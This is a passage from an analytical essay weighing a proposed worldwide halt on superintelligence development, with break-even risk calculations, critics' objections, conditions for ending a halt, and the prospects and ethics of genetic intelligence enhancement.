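The paper leaves out people not yet born. Critics online objected that the same reasoning could have led earlier generations to gamble humanity's future on slim hopes of immortality. Olle Häggström, who at 58 has more to gain from an early launch than most people, argues in *Full speed ahead* that speeding up AI is abhorrent in present circumstances.

Even a little concern for later generations lengthens the wait. The reader who corrected the table also calculated how long people would wait if they would give up a tenth of their own expected years for humanity's future. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years, and they can still expect to live about 1,000 years.

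If only humanity's survival counts, delay is still risky, because something else might destroy humanity first. If the chance of that is b a year, superintelligence would remove it, and a fraction g of the AI risk disappears each year, the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to b / (b + g). With b at 0.1 percent and g at 10 percent, that is about 1 percent. Reaching it takes 29 years from a starting risk of 20 percent and 44 years from 95 percent. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) similarly found that a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to take, and that selfish people should accept a higher one.

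A delay of decades makes sense if the danger starts high, research reduces it steadily and future people count. A permanent ban needs much stronger assumptions. In Bostrom's tables, never launching is best only when safety does not improve at all. If the risk falls by 0.1 percent a year, some of the recommended waits exceed 800 years, which would amount to a permanent ban for everyone now alive. People might also reject superintelligence permanently because they do not want the very long lives it could bring, or because they value a world that humans run. Those reasons would hold even if alignment were perfect, so they are separate from MIRI's argument.

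### Critics who reject the trade

No government has tried the pause that Belrose warned about, so most of the essay's predictions are untested. Belrose was right that a global pause was unlikely, at least for the first three years. Belrose also predicted, in a passage quoted on the wiki page *Nora Belrose*, that illegal labs in pausing countries would secretly train models on hardware in other countries. American export controls partly test this prediction. Smugglers have evaded them on a large scale, so Belrose was right to expect evasion. But the smuggled chips went to China, whose government had not agreed to any limit. Under the MIRI draft, the Chinese government would help stop the smugglers.

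Belrose also expected a pause to cause a "winter" in alignment research, in which plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy because nobody could test them. That is less likely now that researchers have much stronger models to study, but during a halt nobody could check whether their findings held for even stronger models.

Kapoor and colleagues object to making capability the main target of control. They expect AI to transform society, but think its effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations can change than by the technology. They note that some of the AI industry's fiercest critics share its belief that superintelligence would overcome such limits. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to stay widely available, and they want institutional reform and a society much better able to withstand misuse and accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier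 version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

Resilience is worth having under almost any policy. Better-defended computer networks and faster vaccine production would help if a halt failed or if nobody ever built a superintelligence. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can give society valuable time. But resilience can replace a halt only if society would survive the worst AI accident. Slow hospitals and cautious regulators can delay an AI that needs their cooperation, but MIRI fears an AI that could act without it.

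Others deny that AI is unusually dangerous. Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, treats it as a roughly normal science, with risks like those of physics or biology but perhaps greater. Gyges argues that demands for a ban distract from better measures, such as safety tests and rules for releasing models. Gyges also points out that frontier AI needs enormous amounts of electricity, so it can't suddenly become far more powerful in somebody's basement, and perhaps five companies need watching. Those limits are reassuring, but they also make a halt easier to enforce. Gyges concedes that much more efficient methods are plausible and would make rapid growth in AI's power a real worry.

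### The break-even probability of doom

Suppose a halt lasts twenty years. Let p be the chance of doom without it, f the fraction of that risk still left when it ends, and A the chance that whatever we value survives the halt itself. If we ignore the value of the twenty years, the halt is worth its cost when

A(1 − fp) > 1 − p, which means p > (1 − A) / (1 − fA).

A is about 0.83 for people now alive, because about one in six of them will die within twenty years. For future generations, A is about 0.98 if other disasters have a 0.1 percent chance each year of destroying humanity. The risk that the halt leads to permanent tyranny lowers A further, as would the risk of war. In the table, tyranny counts as being as bad as extinction.

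| Whose losses count, and what twenty years achieve | Break-even p with no added risk of tyranny | With a 5% risk of tyranny | With a 35% risk of tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today; AI risk falls by 90% | 18% | 23% | 48% |
| People alive today; AI risk falls by half | 29% | 34% | 63% |
| Future generations; AI risk falls by 90% | 2% | 8% | 39% |
| Future generations; AI risk falls by half | 4% | 13% | 53% |

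MIRI's leaders, who put the probability of doom above 90 percent, would favour the halt in every case. At the 10 percent that Scher and colleagues use, the halt is worthwhile only for someone who counts future generations and thinks tyranny unlikely. Belrose puts the risk from misalignment at 1 to 2 percent and the risk of tyranny at roughly 35 percent. With that risk of tyranny, the misalignment risk would have to be at least twenty times higher before a halt made sense. Neither Gyges nor Kapoor and colleagues give a probability, but anyone who thinks AI is about as dangerous as other sciences would presumably put it below 2 percent. At that level, no version of the halt would be worthwhile on these assumptions.

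## Deciding when a halt can end

MIRI wants humanity to build superintelligence one day, so governments would need a way to decide when it is safe to resume development. Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions governments might set.

1. Alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving the problems they worked on.
2. Experts have reached a settled consensus that particular methods would align a superintelligence.
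3. Governments have strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems.
4. A single project, monitored by the whole world, does the work and proceeds with due caution.

Leaders could add other conditions for ending a halt, such as a plan for mass unemployment or safeguards against one group gaining too much power. Scher and colleagues leave the details open.

The United States and China would both have to agree to lift the halt, so a passing wish to relax the limits could not end it. But whichever country expected to lose the next race could also prolong the halt after researchers had met every condition. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders might have to weigh the risk that a secret project would succeed against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If leaders chose to build it, the halt would end for a worse reason, whether or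 not anyone had met the four conditions.

### Who could certify a solution

During a halt, researchers could show success only on today's models and on small new ones, not on the first system able to kill everyone. The decision to resume would therefore depend mostly on the second condition, expert consensus.

Yudkowsky and Soares have little faith in such a consensus. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on their book's website, they repeat their claim that people cannot reliably tell when they have solved alignment. In a passage reproduced in *Upgrading the AI Safety Community*, Yudkowsky guesses that today's kind of researchers, given a hundred years, would settle on a "plausible-sounding non-solution" that killed everyone. If he is right, a field could meet the first two conditions and still be about to cause a catastrophe.

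To see how good the reviewers would have to be, suppose that one plan in twenty is sound and that reviewers approve 90 percent of the sound ones (both figures are invented).

| Share of unsound plans that reviewers wrongly approve | Chance that an approved plan is sound |
|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 98% |

Even reviewers who caught nine of every ten bad plans, a good rate in most fields, would approve two unsound plans for every sound one. Governments could reduce this error by having several teams, including some chosen by the rival country, look for flaws in each plan, and by giving each team a veto. Three teams that each let through 10 percent of bad plans would together let through only 0.1 percent if their mistakes were independent. But experts who learned from the same textbooks would probably share some blind spots, which is what Yudkowsky fears.

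The people doing the certifying might also be less capable than today's. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* argues that American government has been getting worse at handling complex problems, so a delay could easily push the arrival of superintelligence into a less competent period. This is a reasonable objection to a pause that ends on a fixed date. It is weaker against a halt that ends only when conditions are met, because a government that recognised its own weakness could wait longer, though incompetent governments often fail to recognise it.

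### Whether the draft has an exit plan

Some supporters of Plan A complain that the draft has no real exit plan. They say it restricts the research and computing power that alignment researchers would use, and does nothing comparable to speed up their work. Defenders answer that the draft creates a body with the power to change the rules, which could judge safety cases once researchers produced credible ones. They think anything more specific would be guesswork and should be left to people who will know more. The critics reply that the world would return to Plan A once the body began approving stronger models.

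The defenders are right that governments could end the halt without a list of tests written in 2025. But a procedure for changing the rules does not specify what researchers have to achieve. Scher and colleagues' timetable includes a stage for solving the problems of superintelligence but gives it no milestones or budget. A better agreement would name some of those problems at the start, fund work on them, and publish the evidence required. It would also raise the limits in small steps once the conditions were met. The critics are right that this last phase would look much like Plan A, and the main disagreement is about how much researchers must know before it begins.

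### Why Yudkowsky and Soares want abler researchers

If today's researchers cannot tell a good plan from a bad one, giving them more time may not help. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore favour enhancing human intelligence during the halt. They think alignment is solvable in principle but may be beyond even the best living scientists, since nothing guarantees that people can solve every problem they face. They would rely on people one or two steps smarter than Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann to do the research, rather than leaving it to AI.

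Yudkowsky and Soares start from the example of Einstein, who worked out general relativity from very little evidence, long before satellites made its effects on clocks easy to see. They argue that researchers who get only one try at superintelligence would need that kind of foresight. They hope that more capable people would notice when they were rationalising, and would eventually stop expecting ideas to work when they would not. These researchers could then design a superintelligence instead of growing one.

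They also argue that humans come "pre-aligned". An enhanced person would have much the same brain structure and emotions as everyone else, and other people could understand their motives. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the same website, adds that people have some chance of telling who is actually kind.

The comparison with AI is fair, because we know far more about what to expect from a clever human than from a new kind of mind. The hope that greater intelligence will stop people trusting bad ideas is less well founded. Einstein and von Neumann were about as intelligent as anyone has ever been, and both still trusted bad ideas. Einstein spent his last decades on a unified theory that failed, and von Neumann favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

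Yudkowsky and Soares present enhancement as the most promising of several possible ways to end the halt, but they are unsure it would work. Someone who dislikes enhancement can still support the halt.

### What embryo selection can achieve

The simplest method is for a couple having IVF to test their embryos' DNA and implant the one with the highest predicted intelligence. American companies such as Nucleus and Herasight were already offering these predictions by 2025. The prediction is a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants that are more common in people who do well on intelligence tests.

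The expected gain from choosing the best of n embryos, compared with choosing at random, is

gain = i × σ × r.

Here i is the selection intensity, the number of standard deviations by which the best of n random draws exceeds the average. For ten embryos it is about 1.54. The second factor, σ, is the standard deviation of genetic differences in IQ between siblings, which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom took to be 7.5 points in a 2014 paper. The last factor, r, is the predictor's accuracy, the correlation between predicted and true genetic values. With a perfect predictor, r is 1 and the gain is 1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 points.

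Real predictors are much less accurate. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former alignment researcher who now works on enhancement, reports in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) that the best public scores explain a little over 12 percent of the variation in IQ. Shulman and Bostrom's figure implies that these inherited differences account for about half of all variation, so r is √(0.12/0.5), or 0.49. Scores are also less accurate at predicting differences between siblings, because they partly reflect family circumstances, which siblings share. The last column of the table assumes this halves the accuracy.

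| Number of embryos | Perfect predictor | Score explaining 12% of variation | Same score, half as accurate between siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 9.2 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 11.9 | 6.0 |

In 2019 Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated that selecting embryos with the genetic scores then available would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average. In most of the large families they studied with grown children, the child with the highest score for height was not the tallest, so the gain for any one family is very uncertain. The gain is also smaller when some embryos fail to develop after transfer. Increasing the number of embryos from ten to a thousand only doubles it.

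A small rise in average IQ can greatly increase the number of people with very high IQs. In a million ordinary children, about 32 would have an IQ above 160. If every child gained 5.7 points, about 145 would, and if every child gained 30 points, nearly 23,000 would. Embryo selection could modestly increase the number of exceptional scientists if millions of parents used it, but it would not produce people more capable than Einstein.

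### Methods that might achieve more

Benson-Tilsen wants there to be many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above average, a level found in about one person in a trillion. This corresponds to an IQ of 205, though IQ tests aren't meaningful that high. The next table compares the main routes to this goal, mostly using Benson-Tilsen's estimates.

| Route | How it would work | Possible gain | Main obstacle |
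|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | Parents implant the IVF embryo with the best score | About 3 to 6 points from ten embryos | Weak predictors and few embryos |
| Repeated selection | Scientists grow eggs and sperm from stem cells, combine them and select again, several times | About 50 points | Getting the cells into a state from which a healthy baby can develop |
| Germline editing | Scientists change many variants in a cell that will become a baby | Large in principle | Many accurate edits, and often the same cell problem |
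| Editing in adults | Doctors deliver gene editors to brain cells | 30 to 45 points at the very most | Delivery, damaged DNA and a brain that has finished developing |
| Brain interfaces | Surgeons link distant parts of a brain, or two brains, through electrodes | Unknown | Too few connections, and electrodes that kill neurons |

Repeated selection would run through several generations in a laboratory. Scientists would take stem cells from the best embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, make new embryos and choose again, so the final child's genetic parents would be cell lines that had never grown into people. Five rounds of choosing the best of ten would add about 58 points with a perfect predictor, but only 14 to 28 with the scores in the previous table, and somewhat less as the useful variation ran out.

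Another version selects among cells that have just gone through meiosis, the division that shuffles genes and makes eggs and sperm. Benson-Tilsen estimates that if scientists learned to trigger meiosis in cells they can grow in a dish, they could raise a genome's score by more than ten standard deviations in a few months, for very roughly $100,000. A score that explains 12 percent of the variation in IQ has a correlation with IQ of just over one third, so each standard deviation of the score corresponds to about 5 IQ points, and ten correspond to about 50.

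That would be extraordinary, but only about half of Benson-Tilsen's goal for a child of average parents. The estimate might also be too high. Prediction is weaker between siblings, which could halve the gain, and nobody has lived with such a genome, so the effects may not keep adding up as they do in ordinary people.

Germline editing can introduce variants that neither parent carries. But most variants change IQ by only a small fraction of a point, and a genetic score often identifies a stretch of DNA without showing which change in it affects IQ. A large gain would probably require hundreds of edits, and a mistake could harm the child and the child's descendants.

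Benson-Tilsen considers the cell's epigenetic state the main bottleneck for the stronger genetic methods. This state is the pattern of chemical marks that controls which genes are active. Cells grown in a dish often lack the correct marks found in natural eggs and sperm, and errors can cause serious disorders. Researchers have bred healthy mice from eggs grown from stem cells but have not shown that the method is safe for people.

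Brain interfaces would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but existing implants make fewer than 10,000 connections, and Benson-Tilsen thinks a major effect would probably take more than a million. Teaching people to think better would cost less, and Yudkowsky's followers tried it. According to Palladium, their training programmes did not deliver the promised improvement, and by about 2017 the movement had given up on them as a way to change the world.

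### Whether a halt would last long enough

Even a perfect genetic method would take about two decades to help, because the children would have to grow up first. Benson-Tilsen allows 15 to 20 years for this in *FAQ* (2026), which defends the approach against people who expect AI sooner. The other figures in this table are guesses.

| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a safe method | 5 years | 15 years |
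| Pregnancy and growing up | 16 years | 21 years |
| Solving alignment | 5 years | 20 years |
| Total | 26 years | 56 years |

Benson-Tilsen concedes that the method is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it cannot run alongside an AI race and needs a halt first. But the halt may not last that long. Under the more hopeful of the earlier assumptions about deals failing, a halt would have a 29 percent chance of lasting 26 years and a 15 percent chance of lasting 56.

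Benson-Tilsen replies that even an unlikely exit is worth bringing closer. Suppose AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving in each year that it has not already come. Making the world safe in year 40 instead of year 50 then prevents a catastrophe with probability

0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 5%.

With a yearly chance of 10 percent, which Benson-Tilsen calls extremely aggressive, the benefit is still about 1 percent. This figure is more relevant to a halt than the earlier one, because Eli Lifland's estimate of how often a deal would fail works out at about 9 percent a year. Both figures assume that enhancement is certain to make the world safe. If it has one chance in five of doing so, the earlier figure falls to 1 percent and this one to 0.2 percent. That could still justify much more research, given how few people work on enhancement, but it would be reckless to rely on it as the only way to end a halt.

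Methods for adults could shorten the wait, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that they would arrive sooner without an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Geneticists can learn from millions of existing people, whereas a scientist who alters one adult's brain might wait a year for a single result. Animal experiments help little because nobody can measure animal intelligence in a way that carries over to humans. This work is all at an early stage. In April 2026, TsviBT was still looking for researchers to take on basic projects, from reproductive epigenetics to ethics and policy (*SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*, 2026).

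### Whether abler people would make the world safer

The Oxford philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson argued that cognitive enhancement would speed up science and so help a few malicious people build weapons of mass destruction. Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* describes their fear that a single person might soon be able to wipe out all life on Earth. Benson-Tilsen answers in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that wisdom and good judgement are also difficult mental tasks, and that smarter people would probably be better at them.

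Intelligence probably helps with judgement, but the method can select only for what scientists measure. The scores predict test results and years of schooling. No large genetic study has measured the quality Yudkowsky and Soares most want, which is the ability to notice that one's own favourite theory is wrong. Benson-Tilsen hopes that if enough children benefit, some will have the other necessary qualities by chance. That is plausible, but someone would then have to identify those children, which is the original problem of telling good judgement from bad.

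More intelligent people might also build dangerous AI sooner. Benson-Tilsen takes this worry seriously in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (January 2026), which distinguishes between scaling up known methods and looking for new ones. The search for new methods depends more on difficult ideas, so very intelligent people would speed it up more. It can also be done on ordinary computers, where inspectors would struggle to find it. Regulation depends on explaining, negotiating and waiting for people to change their minds, which intelligence speeds up much less. AI companies could also recruit highly intelligent people with very high pay.

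In reply, Benson-Tilsen applies Bostrom's "reversal test". Hardly anyone thinks that making people *less* intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly right. Benson-Tilsen also argues that greater intelligence should help alignment more than it helps developers who disregard safety, because alignment needs careful thought in advance while those developers can proceed by trial and error. Smarter researchers might also see the danger sooner, and if they were already curing diseases, the world would have less reason to gamble on superintelligence.

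The reversal test is useful because it puts the burden of proof on the critics, but it settles little, because the effect of enhancement depends on what the new scientists choose to do. The AI companies already employ many of the smartest people alive, including some who think their work could kill everyone. Enhancement would be safer during a halt than during a race, since the most profitable jobs in frontier AI would be illegal. But it would also make the research ban harder to enforce as the agreement aged.

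### Eugenics, access and the law

Breeding cleverer humans reminds many people of twentieth-century eugenics, under which American states forcibly sterilised more than 60,000 people. Advocates of enhancement want parents to choose freely, which removes the worst feature of that history, but parents could still feel pressure to use the technology if everyone else did. The children could not consent. Some might resent being created partly to solve a problem their elders left them, and it would be wrong to force them to work on it.

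Rich families would probably benefit first from genetic enhancement. Benson-Tilsen wants general access once the expensive early stage is over, and thinks that reserving enhancement for people judged morally good would be impractical and wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the "crack team" of genetically engineered geniuses that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, working in a well-designed institution. General access would avoid fears that a select team might seize power, but it would give up control over what the enhanced people do. Even free access would not make the benefits equal, because most genetic scores come from studies of people with European ancestry and predict much less well for everyone else.

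The law is a further obstacle. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none that expressly allowed it. Since 2015 the US Congress has used budget laws to stop the drug regulator from considering trials of the procedure. When He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, researchers around the world condemned the experiment, and a court later sent him to prison for three years.

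Benson-Tilsen expects opposition to weaken as the techniques are shown to be safe, because the same technology could protect children from disease and millions of families already accept IVF. Governments able to agree on a worldwide halt could presumably also change their laws on embryos. But linking the two causes would lose support for the halt among people who find genetic enhancement repugnant. Yudkowsky and Soares would leave that argument until after the AI companies have stopped, and governments could agree to a halt without settling it first.
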